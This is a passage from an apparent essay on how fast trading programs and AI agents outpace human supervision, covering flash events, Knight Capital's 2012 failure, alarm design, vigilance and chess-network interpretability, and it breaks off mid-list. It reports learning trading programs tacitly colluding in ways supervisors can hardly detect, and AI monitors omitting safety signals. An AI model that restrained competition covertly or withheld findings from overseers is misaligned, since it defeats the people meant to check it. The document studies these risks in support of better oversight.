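The crash of 2010 lasted long enough for people to take part. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) looked for events too fast for human involvement. They published a later version in *Scientific Reports* as *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013). They searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for moves of more than 0.8% in under 1.5 seconds, in which the price changed at least ten times in a row in the same direction. They found 18,520, or about a dozen per trading day across the whole market. Some lasted 25 milliseconds, whereas a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate.

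The sizes of events lasting more than a second followed a power law, in which each doubling in size makes an event rarer by a fixed factor. Ordinary price moves show a similar pattern. When the researchers included shorter events, the sizes no longer fit a power law, which they took as evidence of a separate regime in which only machines trade.

Their theory explains sudden jumps by crowding. In their model, *N* traders watch the last *m* price moves, each simply up or down, and choose among strategies that have recently done well. There are 2^(*m*+1) distinct strategies. If traders outnumber strategies, many of them unknowingly use the same one and buy or sell together. The standard deviation of the price changes is then at least about

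σ = *N* / √(3 × 2^(*m*+1))

With 1,000 traders who watch three price moves, there are 16 strategies and σ is about 144 in the model's units. If the traders watch 12 moves, there are 8,192 strategies, so few traders use the same one, and a different formula for the uncrowded case gives a σ of about 30. Johnson and colleagues suppose that very fast programs must be simple and use little past information, which makes crowding more likely. They acknowledge that other explanations may fit, and that choosing between them may require data on who made each trade.

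Golub and colleagues offer a more ordinary explanation based on the intermarket sweep order, a US order type. US rules protect only the best price on each exchange. Suppose Exchange X has offers to buy 200 shares at \$50.00, 200 at \$49.80 and 200 at \$49.50, while Exchange Y has offers to buy 200 at \$50.00 and 1,000 at \$49.99. A trader who wants to sell 800 shares quickly can send 200 to Y, which satisfies the rule, and 600 to X marked as a sweep order. X executes the 600 immediately, and its price falls by 1%, even though Y still has buyers at \$49.99.

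They examined 5,140 of these events from four volatile months in 2008 and 2010, and traced 68% of them to sweep orders and 5% to orders that exchanges had passed on automatically. The remaining 27% fit neither category. On 7 October 2008, for example, Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6% in under 400 milliseconds through 58 trades, 57 of them marked as sweep orders. The researchers chose months with many events, so the proportions may differ in calmer periods.

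Later work also provides evidence against chains of reacting programs as the cause of these events. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, found that a single market order (an order to trade at whatever price is available) caused the largest part of the price move in at least 60% of events. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, studied 100 heavily traded US shares and counted 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. A third of the 2021 events happened on 28 January, nearly all of them in American Airlines, while traders who had bet against the shares were rushing to buy them back. The biggest jumps tended to involve small amounts of trading, and the gap between the best offers to buy and sell widened before an event began. Henrichs and colleagues conclude that a thin order book, probably caused by cancelled orders,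 matters more than whether people or programs are trading.

This is good evidence against the claim that most of these spikes come from programs triggering one another. It doesn't explain why the order book was so thin. The jump could still be an interaction effect if many programs cancelled their offers at the same moment, each to protect its owner, and an ordinary sale then arrived. That would be a simpler interaction than programs crowding into the same strategy. Henrichs and colleagues could not test this directly because they had data on the best offers but not on the full order book.

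Whatever the cause, a person can't intervene in a price move that lasts 25 milliseconds. Braun and colleagues found that the price returned completely to its old level within the next 100 trades in fewer than 40% of the events.

### Learning traders that stop competing

Interaction between programs can also produce a result that nobody notices because the market stays calm. Suppose two market makers serve investors who trade 20,000 shares an hour. Each can quote widely and earn 2 cents a share, or quote narrowly and earn 1.2 cents. If both quote widely, they split the trades and earn €200 an hour each. If only one quotes narrowly, it takes all the trades and earns €240. If both quote narrowly, each earns €120, and investors get the best deal.

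In a single hour, quoting narrowly always pays more. But if the rival responds to a cut by quoting narrowly for the next three hours, the cut earns €240 + 3 × €120 = €600 over four hours, compared with €800 for keeping the quotes wide. A program that adjusts to its own profits can learn this without being instructed to cooperate or exchanging messages with its rival.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed in simulations that simple learning programs do discover it. Their programs set prices for competing products by Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimated value *Q* for every action *a* in every situation *s*. After each round, the program updates the value of what it just did:

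*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + δ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

Here *r* is the profit from that round, and the last term is the value of the best action in the new situation *s*′. α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ sets how much future profit counts. In the basic version, two programs chose among 15 prices, and each program's situation was the pair of prices from the previous round.

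The programs settled on prices well above the competitive level and typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that perfect cooperation would have brought. The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and both returned to the high price over the following rounds. The programs had therefore learned to punish price cuts, rather than failing to find the competitive price.

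Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a financial market in which several Q-learning traders knew something about an asset's true value. They traded alongside "noise traders", who bought and sold for unrelated reasons, and a market maker that set the price. If the informed traders had competed, they would have placed large orders, pushing the price towards the true value and shrinking their profits. Instead, they learned to place smaller orders and earned more than they would have under competition, while prices reflected less of what they knew.

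Dou, Goldstein and Ji found two ways that trading programs can come to trade cautiously without being written to do so. When there is little noise, an unusual price reveals that a program has traded too aggressively, and the others respond with large orders until restraint returns. This is close to what Calvano and colleagues saw. When there is a lot of noise, prices don't reveal who has traded aggressively, so punishment can't work, but a flaw in how the programs learn has a similar effect. Suppose an aggressive order earns €620 half the time and loses €380 otherwise, an average gain of €120, while a cautious order always earns €100. A program whose first few aggressive orders lose money gives them a low estimated value and stops placing them, so it never gets the results that would correct the estimate. A program whose first aggressive orders make money keeps placing them, but later losses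 can still make it stop. Over time, programs with the same flaw all become too cautious.

Training time is a weaker objection for trading than for shops. Calvano and colleagues' programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. A shop that set one price a day would take about 1,400 years to complete 500,000 rounds. A trading program that decides once a second would complete them in about 21 trading days, and a firm can train one much faster in a simulator. However, market conditions may change before the program finishes learning.

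Another objection is that the simulated markets are too simple, because they contain only a few similar programs that meet repeatedly. In the example above, a third market maker that always quoted narrowly would take the trades, and quoting widely would no longer be profitable. Real markets have many such competitors, and their programs learn in different ways. This makes restraint less likely in a heavily traded share than in a security that only two or three firms trade.

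Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations and found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose only once both had apparently adopted pricing software. The researchers could not inspect the software and had to infer adoption from sudden changes in how a station set prices. The finding is consistent with programs learning to restrain price competition but doesn't prove it, and petrol stations are very different from an exchange.

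A supervisor would find it hard to detect restraint of this kind, because the program earns steady profits, stays within its limits and never communicates with a competitor. The supervisor would have to compare the program's profits with those that competition would have allowed, and in a real market nobody knows that figure exactly.

### Many agents that react alike

Programs don't have to respond to one another to cause trouble together. They may just respond in the same way to the same news. If *n* traders each buy or sell *x* shares with equal probability, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of their combined order is

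*x* √(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)ρ)

If 400 traders each buy or sell 100 shares, their net order is typically about 2,000 shares when they act independently and about 20,000 when the correlation between their trades is 0.25. The correlation makes the swings that the market has to absorb about ten times as large, even though each trader still trades the same number of shares.

Regulators have begun to warn about this, though their warnings concern what could happen rather than a crash that has taken place. In October 2024 the International Monetary Fund warned that AI could make markets faster and more volatile under stress. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that wider use of similar AI models could lead firms to take correlated positions and act alike in a crisis, and that a model might learn to profit from market stress and act to make it more likely. The Financial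 Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, reported in October 2025 that authorities' monitoring of AI in finance was still at an early stage. Wang and Saxena report that the Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown, and that Democrats on a US House committee sent the SEC 13 questions in June 2026, partly about herding by AI trading agents.

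Some evidence suggests that language models act alike. Wang and Saxena cite a study of a prediction market in which ten AI forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. In their own experiment, they gave three models a holding of 300 shares and a made-up report of an investigation into the company's accounts. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold in every case, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of cases. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole holding.

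Hundreds of simulated agents then traded according to these measured decisions, each deciding once every four minutes. The market also included other traders, who bought whenever the price fell below the share's true value. With 400 agents, the fake report caused a fall of at least 5% in every run. The agents' orders all arrived within four minutes, faster than the other traders could buy.

The models behaved less alike when there was no news and only the price moved. A crash that would have lowered the price by 9.2% without any agents lowered it by 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents, because DeepSeek often sold after a fall if its holding had already lost money. Luna never traded on price changes alone, so 400 Luna agents did not deepen the crash. A supervisor who tested one DeepSeek agent would see it cut a loss, as many investors do, and would have no reason to expect a deeper crash.

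Market outcomes became much worse when Wang and Saxena gave each agent a standard safety rule, a stop-loss like those of Programs A, B and C. The rule sold an agent's holding after a 3% loss. In 400 of 450 runs, the price then fell by more than half, because each wave of sales triggered more agents' stop-losses.

### What a backtest leaves out

A backtest would show none of these effects because it replays old prices. Suppose the price in the first example dipped to €49.40 one day last year and then returned to €50.00. A backtest of Program A would record a sale at €49.40 followed by the same recovery. In the live market, A's sale would push the price down to €48.80 and trigger Programs B and C.

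Volume is also fixed in a backtest. Take a rule like the one from 2010, which sells 9% of the previous minute's volume, and suppose for illustration that other investors trade *B* contracts a minute. Fast traders pass each contract on, so that it changes hands *k* times within the next minute. The volume *V* then develops as follows:

*V*(next minute) = *B* + 0.09 × *k* × *V*(this minute)

If *B* is 10,000, a backtest on that recorded volume shows the rule selling 900 contracts a minute. With *k* = 5, the live volume settles at about 18,200 and the rule sells about 1,640 a minute. With *k* = 10, the rule sells 9,000 a minute. Once *k* exceeds about 11, the volume never settles, and the rule sells faster every minute until it has nothing left. This threshold depends on both rules, so testing the selling rule alone would not reveal it.

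A backtest can even lead a learning market maker to adopt the wrong strategy. The rival's recorded quotes stay wide whatever the program does, so quoting narrowly appears to earn 4 × €240 = €960 over four hours. Against a live rival that narrows its own quotes in response, it earns €600.

A firm can test its program in a simulated market where the other traders react to it, but the result depends on how the firm assumes they behave. When Wang and Saxena gave each of the 400 agents its own decision interval of between one and ten minutes, the fake report crashed the market in 13% of runs instead of all of them. A firm can't see its competitors' programs, so it doesn't know which assumption is more realistic.

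Trading live with small amounts avoids these assumptions, since the other traders are real. But a small order may not trigger the reaction the firm is testing for. If a firm tested the market in the first example by selling 1,000 shares, the price would fall by 6 cents to €49.94, well short of Program A's limit, and selling would appear safe.

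## Noticing a fault while there is still time to act

A trading firm can't find every fault by testing, so it also has to notice faults during live trading. Even a supervisor who notices a fault within a minute may be too late if the program loses money fast enough. Norbert Wiener described this difficulty in the 1960 article that started his dispute with Arthur Samuel.

### Wiener's argument about speed

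Wiener argued that people can lose control of a machine simply because it is fast:

1. Within a limited range of tasks, machines work much faster and more precisely than people, even if they are no more intelligent.
2. People may therefore understand what a machine is doing only long after it has finished.
3. Criticism that arrives after the damage can't prevent it, however correct it is.
4. People decide what to do next from information about what has happened so far. A way to stop the machine is not enough if they lack the information that would tell them to use it.
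5. To prevent a disaster, people's understanding must therefore keep pace with the machine. If it can't, they had better be sure beforehand that they have given the machine the purpose they really want.

Wiener compared the person in step 4 to a patient with locomotor ataxia. The patient's muscles and motor nerves may be healthy, but he can't stand up because he gets no signals from his muscles and tendons about the position of his body. A trading supervisor with a working off switch but a frozen screen also lacks the feedback needed to act.

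In another of Wiener's examples, the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy makes a broom carry water and nearly drowns because he doesn't know how to stop it. He can see the water rising, but he might have drowned while looking up the right charm in his master's library. The owner of a bottle factory can stop production whenever he likes, but if he has programmed the factory for maximum output, he may go bankrupt from a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier.

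A bottle factory is slow by a computer's standards. Wiener wrote that such problems arise whenever two controllers work on very different time scales, whichever is faster. A supervisor's main concern is how much damage the machine does before anyone responds.

### The cost of a minute

If a fault loses money at a steady rate, the total harm is

harm = rate of loss × (time to detect + time to diagnose + time to act)

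Knight Capital lost about \$460 million on 1 August 2012 through a fault that lasted about 45 minutes, an average of \$10.2 million a minute. At this rate, the firm would have lost about \$72 million if a supervisor had taken one minute to notice the fault, five to find its cause and one to disconnect the system.

Saving a minute reduces the harm equally whether it is saved in noticing the fault, diagnosing it or stopping the program, so a faster off switch helps little if diagnosis takes half an hour. Slowing the program so that it loses at half the rate halves the harm, as does halving the supervisor's response time.

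The formula is an approximation. The rate of loss can rise if the fault spreads or if a supervisor's attempted repair makes it worse. The harm can also continue after the program stops, because the firm still owns shares it did not intend to buy.

### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

The fullest account of the case is the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings. Knight accounted for about 10% of trading in listed US shares. A program called SMARS split many of Knight's customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges.

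SMARS contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. A counter had stopped Power Peg from sending more small orders once the customer had all the shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS and didn't test Power Peg again. Without the counter, Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely if anything switched it on.

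In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, which would start on 1 August. Knight's programmers marked orders for this programme with a flag that had once switched on Power Peg, and they meant to delete the old Power Peg code. From 27 July Knight installed the new code in stages on its eight SMARS servers, but a technician missed one server. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

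The first warnings came at 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when another of Knight's systems began sending staff automatic emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally didn't read them. Staff had 89 minutes to find the fault before it lost any money, about twice as long as the incident lasted.

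When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg. In response to 212 customer orders, it sent millions of orders to the exchanges, which led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. Part of Knight's software recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but SMARS never received this information, so the eighth server kept sending orders.

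Knight's senior staff saw at the opening that large positions were building up in the 33 Account. They had great difficulty diagnosing the problem because the account held positions from several sources, and they couldn't quickly tell where these came from. Their main monitoring screen, PMON, gave no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so anyone watching had to remember them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, so its figures were wrong that morning.

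The 33 Account had a \$2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to any control that could stop orders. By the end, the firm held about \$3.5 billion of shares it had bought by mistake and owed about \$3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. If these positions grew steadily and all went into the 33 Account, they passed its limit in about a second. At that rate, an automatic stop at \$200 million, a hundred times the limit, would have come after about 80 seconds. Knight eventually lost about 7% of the positions' combined value, and a 7% loss on \$200 million would have been \$14 million.

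Knight had a price control that kept orders within 9.5% of the best price in the market, but it didn't apply to these 212 orders because Knight had received them before the market opened. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with the orders entering it.

The technology team looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted repair, they suspected the new code, which had gone into use that morning, and removed it from the seven servers where it worked. This made the fault worse, because Power Peg was still present on those servers and further customer orders now activated it there too. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide its staff in such an incident and needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

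In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%, so some other investors paid more or received less than they otherwise would have, while others gained. Knight later paid \$12 million to settle the SEC's charges (SEC, 2013).

The fault involved no search or learning, and any of Knight's programmers could have understood Power Peg's rule once they knew it was running. Speed and poor information were enough to keep the supervisors from stopping it in time, as Wiener had predicted. But step 5 of his argument would not have helped, because Knight had the right purpose (to fill 212 customer orders) and the code failed to carry it out. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the incident, and so could a procedure that made the emails part of Knight's monitoring.

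### Why most alarms are false

Whether staff should drop everything for an automatic message depends on how often such messages turn out to matter. When faults are rare, few of them do, even if the detector is very good, although the 97 emails look like an obvious warning in hindsight.

Take an alarm that checks a trading system once a minute during the 390 minutes of a US trading day. The system develops a serious fault once in 100 days, so the probability *p* of a new fault in any minute is 1 in 39,000. The alarm catches a share *h* = 99% of faults and goes off wrongly in a share *f* = 0.1% of normal minutes. The probability that an alarm is genuine is

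*ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*) = 2.5%

In 100 days, the alarm goes off about 39 times when nothing is wrong and once for a real fault. That is manageable for one system, but a supervisor responsible for 50 gets about 20 false alarms a day and a real one every other day. Spending ten minutes on each alarm takes more than three hours a day, and a fault like Knight's would lose about \$100 million during a ten-minute check.

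Catching the last 1% of faults would barely change the proportion of alarms that are genuine. Cutting false alarms by 90% would raise it to 20%, but a less sensitive alarm usually misses more faults or goes off later.

A better way to reduce false alarms is to test for something that should never happen, rather than something unusual. If a customer orders 200 shares, the router should never buy 300 for that order, however strange the market is. An alarm based on this rule gives a false alarm only if its data or code are wrong. It would have caught Power Peg almost at once, but it can't detect a strategy that picks the wrong shares if it buys the correct number of them.

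An alarm that is usually false may still be worth acting on. If an alarm means a 2.5% chance of a \$100 million loss, the expected loss from ignoring it is \$2.5 million. If pausing the system costs less than that, the firm should pause it rather than wait until a person is reasonably sure there is a fault.

### What long watching does to people

Asking someone to watch the system directly is a poor substitute for reliable alarms. Writing about chemical plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

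Her half-hour figure goes back to experiments by N. H. Mackworth, whose volunteers watched for occasional brief signals and became worse at detecting them over a long watch. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed.

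Researchers still disagree about what declines. Watchers may get worse at telling a signal from normal variation, or they may just want stronger evidence before they report one. Signal detection theory separates the two by measuring sensitivity as

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

where *z* converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve. A watcher who reports 84% of signals and raises a false alarm for 2.3% of normal events has *d*′ = 1 − (−2) = 3. An hour later, the same person reports only 69% of signals. If false alarms have also fallen, to 0.6%, *d*′ is 0.5 − (−2.5) = 3, and the person has merely become more cautious. If false alarms are still at 2.3%, *d*′ has dropped to 2.5.

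Klein and Feltmate add that watchers may stop looking for a while, which lowers both rates and is hard to distinguish from the other two explanations. The difference matters to a firm because it can tell a cautious watcher to report doubtful cases, but this won't help a watcher who isn't looking.

Experience doesn't seem to keep people's attention from declining. *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, a commentary on this research, reports that trained lifeguards, regardless of experience, become significantly worse at detecting drowning swimmers within ten minutes of continuous watching.

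A recent experiment gives a milder result. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) had 12 volunteers spend about 90 minutes judging the actions of a simulated autopilot. The volunteers reacted more slowly after longer waits, but their judgements stayed about 90% accurate throughout. This figure excludes the roughly 10% of actions they did not respond to. The longest wait was only 92 seconds, while someone watching a trading system may wait months for a serious fault.

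Rarity makes people miss targets even when they have not been watching for long. In one experiment in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people missed more than half of the targets when only 10% of the items were targets. Combining several people's judgements reduced misses in almost all the other conditions, but not in this one, because a majority vote increases misses when each person is more likely to miss a target than catch it. If nine people each independently miss a target 55% of the time, their majority vote misses it 62% of the time. A firm that adds watchers should therefore let any one of them raise the alarm, and accept more false alarms.

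### Over-reliance on automation

People also watch less carefully because they trust the system. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) distinguishes automation complacency, which is expecting a system to work without knowing whether it will, from automation bias, which is relying on it without checking what it does. It also cites research suggesting that as the level of automation increases, routine work improves but people get much worse at monitoring for failures and responding to them.

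Bainbridge saw a deeper problem than inattention. A firm automates a decision because a computer makes it better or faster than a person, then asks a person to check that the computer is making it correctly. Nobody can verify such decisions as the computer makes them, so the person can only judge whether the results look acceptable. The person cannot do even that if the firm automated the decision because human judgement was not good enough.

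She also warned that automatic control can hide a developing failure by compensating for it, until the problem is too large to control. For example, when buyers are disappearing from a market, an execution algorithm might keep selling on schedule by accepting slightly lower prices, and a supervisor who checks only the schedule would see nothing wrong.

In a review that takes its title, *Ironies of Automation*, from her paper, Strauch (2017) concluded that these problems remained unresolved despite three and a half decades of research and accident investigations.

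### Recent experiments with AI agents

AI coding agents are now convenient for studying supervision, because researchers can hide a known fault in an agent's work and see whether people find it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six tasks each with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it failed an automatic check, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it passed the check but contained a silent defect that broke one of the written requirements.

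Although the participants knew that the check covered only basic functions, they found and fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a manager would have learned little by asking whether they were sure. The time they spent was more informative. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

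A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the visible failure was in the task just before, and 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

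The experiment probably overstates how well people notice faults in real systems, because two-thirds of the tasks contained a defect and people find frequent faults more easily than rare ones. But the participants had no money at stake, and a trader might check more carefully.

Speed makes supervision harder. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising agents that operate a computer screen. One panel showed the agent's written plan and another showed its actions. Eight supervisors described switching between the two, and they often missed actions because the screen changed too quickly.

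People also review less as they get used to an agent. CFA UK, a society of investment professionals, carries a summary of research by the AI company Anthropic on its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent work without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They may have become complacent, or they may have stopped reading every routine step to focus on suspicious ones. The figures fit either explanation because they count interruptions, not the faults people caught.

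*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 AI agent systems in use, of which 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the work. It also describes a test of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one system needed people to review 39.2% of its work, and the other needed 29.6%. A firm therefore can't work out how many supervisors it will need from a system's accuracy alone.

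### Machines that watch machines

A program could do the watching instead. It doesn't get bored, and it can check every order in far less than a second. Bainbridge thought that automatic alarms had to watch for unlikely faults. For failures that develop within seconds and without warning, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the possible harm was unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. In the flash crash of 2010, an exchange's automatic safeguard stopped trading within a moment of the lowest price, faster than a committee could have acted.

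*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) sensibly proposes that machines check properties that require no judgement and people review the rest. Knight could easily have automated the comparison between a customer's order and the shares bought. It already had controls that automatically stopped some of one trading group's strategies when they passed their profit-and-loss limits.

A monitoring program at Knight automatically detected an error that morning and sent 97 messages about it. The warnings had no effect because nobody had linked them to an action. A monitor speeds up the response only if it can stop the system itself or reach a person who knows what to do.

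A monitor can also fail. Bainbridge asked who would notice that, and suggested "alarms on alarms" where necessary. A firm can avoid an endless chain of monitors by making the trading system depend on the monitor. If the system needs an "all clear" every second to keep sending orders, trading stops when the monitor stops working, and everybody notices. Trading will sometimes stop unnecessarily as a result. A monitor that keeps sending "all clear" while missing faults is more dangerous, so the firm should also regularly test the monitor with orders it ought to reject.

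Several monitors give less protection if the same problem can make them all fail. Two independent monitors that each miss 1% of faults will both miss only one fault in 10,000. If half of each monitor's misses come from a price feed they share, both will miss about one in 200, which is 50 times as many. Heavy trading is another shared cause, since it can make a fault more expensive while slowing down the monitor, as it did with PMON.

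Unlike fixed rules, an AI model used as a monitor could in principle notice anything odd, but its assigned task may limit what it reports. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes models that leave out safety-critical signals when given a particular task, even though they would otherwise report them. A model told to look for oversized orders may therefore fail to mention that the orders are all for the wrong company.

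### What remains for people

How much a person can help depends on how fast a fault loses money. The following table shows how long three faults take to lose \$1 million.

| Rate of loss | Time to lose \$1 million | What can respond in time |
|---|---|---|
| \$10.2 million a minute (Knight's average) | 6 seconds | An automatic control |
| \$10,000 a minute | 100 minutes | A supervisor alerted by an alarm |
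| \$10,000 a trading day | 100 trading days | A supervisor who reviews the system regularly |

People have to prepare for the fastest faults beforehand by choosing limits, connecting them to something that stops orders, and deciding how many false stops they can tolerate. They also have to consider faults that differ from the last one. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly \$7.5 million because one of its trading desks had left test data in a live system. According to the SEC, the firm made changes to prevent the same problem but didn't consider more broadly whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

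After an automatic stop, someone has to work out what happened. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor called to the screen by an alarm has had no such preparation, and also loses skill through lack of practice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* puts this as "Oversight degrades the overseer". Bainbridge recommended practice on simulators, and thought the most reliable systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice at work. Staff can't rehearse an unknown fault, but they can practise a general rule, such as disconnecting the system first and looking for the cause afterwards.

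The slow fault in the last row leaves plenty of time to act, but it may be the hardest to notice. Suppose the fund's daily results are independent and have a standard deviation of \$200,000. Over 100 days, the total has a standard deviation of \$2 million, so a \$1 million loss from the fault doesn't stand out. The accumulated loss would take 1,600 trading days, more than six years, to reach two standard deviations, and by then it would be \$16 million. Like the owner of the bottle factory, the supervisor could have stopped the system at any time. To find such a fault sooner, the supervisor has to examine why the program makes its trades instead of waiting for the fault to show up in the profits.

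## Understanding why the system acted

Someone who asks why a program made a trade may want to know its objective, the mechanism that produced the trade, how to predict the next one, or how to justify the one it made. People call all four "understanding", but a person can have any one of them without the others.

### Four kinds of understanding

Suppose a chess program moves its knight to a square where a pawn can capture it. A beginner watching the game knows that the program's objective is to win, but not how losing a knight could help. The engineer who wrote the program knows its mechanism, including how the network generates candidate moves and how the search compares them, but she is a weak player and could not have named this move in advance. Anyone running a copy of the program could have predicted the move without understanding it. A grandmaster can justify the move by showing that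 once the pawn takes the knight, a rook gives checkmate.

The grandmaster's justification is about the position, not the program, so it would be just as good if the program had chosen the move at random. Similarly, a fund manager may justify buying a share by saying it was cheap, when the program bought it because a data feed had mixed up two companies. This justification might satisfy a client, or even a regulator who wants the firm to explain its algorithms, but the fault would remain, and to find it the firm has to know how the program came to buy the share.

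### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

Deep Blue used hand-written features to evaluate chess positions, but AlphaZero's network learned its own way of representing them, which might have been impossible for people to interpret. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tested whether it was. The network converts a position into thousands of numbers, layer by layer. For each of many human concepts, such as passed pawns or mobility, they trained a probe, a simple formula that estimates the concept from a weighted sum of the numbers in one layer. If the probe works on new positions, that layer contains information about the concept.

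Many of the probes worked, often better than a similar formula applied to the raw position, so the network must compute something close to these concepts. McGrath and colleagues also tried to reproduce the network's value estimate from human concepts at different stages of training. Early on, the estimate depended mainly on material (the pieces each side had left). King safety and mobility became important only later.

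However, the network matched the human concepts only partly, and McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that a probe detects only correlation. A network can contain information about king safety without using it to choose a move. To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers have to change it and see whether the move changes.

### Look-ahead inside Leela Chess Zero

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, ran this kind of experiment on Leela Chess Zero, a strong open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. They studied only its policy network, without the search, to find out whether it had learned to look ahead internally or relied entirely on rules of thumb about the current position. For this test, they collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version does not.

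In one of them, White's knight moves to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The experiment had four steps:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and record the probability it gives to the right first move.
2. Change one detail of the board, such as adding or removing a piece, so that the network prefers a different move.
3. Run the network on the changed board and copy the numbers that one of its layers produces for a single square.
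4. Run the network on the original puzzle again, but with the copied numbers in place of its own for that square, and see how far the probability of the right move falls.

Replacing the numbers for most squares made little difference. The exceptions included the square of White's second move, h4 in this puzzle, where the average effect was equivalent to cutting the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. The network's choice therefore depends on information about a move that White has not yet made. The researchers also found a component that passes information from the square of the later move to the square of the first. A probe could read White's second move from the network's numbers with 92% accuracy.

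Jenner and colleagues chose hard puzzles with a single best line, so they don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found traces of moves up to seven half-moves ahead, and evidence that the network represents more than one line of play. The mechanism varied greatly with the type of position.

Knowing about this mechanism isn't enough to predict the network's move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the same network would choose after each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 puzzles, it would have chosen the right move after an earlier layer, but its final output was a different move. The network solved 23,601 puzzles that met the same selection rules.

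Look-ahead worked normally in the failed puzzles, but the network's last layers increasingly favoured safe moves. As a result, the network often rejected a winning sacrifice, even when it led to checkmate on the next move. When the researchers shifted the network's internal numbers away from safe play, it found the right move in 71.7% of these puzzles. Someone who knew only that the network looks ahead would have expected it to solve all of them. The full program adds a search, which can correct some of these mistakes.

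Knowledge of how a network behaves may also stop applying when conditions change. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) describes another network that is rated 2,750 in standard chess but plays much closer to amateur level when the pieces start in shuffled positions (Chess960), a weakness nobody could have learned about from its standard games.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

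A probe for human concepts can't find an idea that people don't already have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for such ideas and tried to teach them to grandmasters. They represent a concept as a vector **v**, a list of weights for the numbers in one layer of the network, with as many of the weights as possible set to zero. Their method had four stages:

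1. They picked positions from AlphaZero's games in which two late versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. The ideas behind these moves are likely to be ones that AlphaZero learned late.
2. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines that its search had rated lower, and looked for a **v** that separates them.
3. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others, to see whether the concept was teachable. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.
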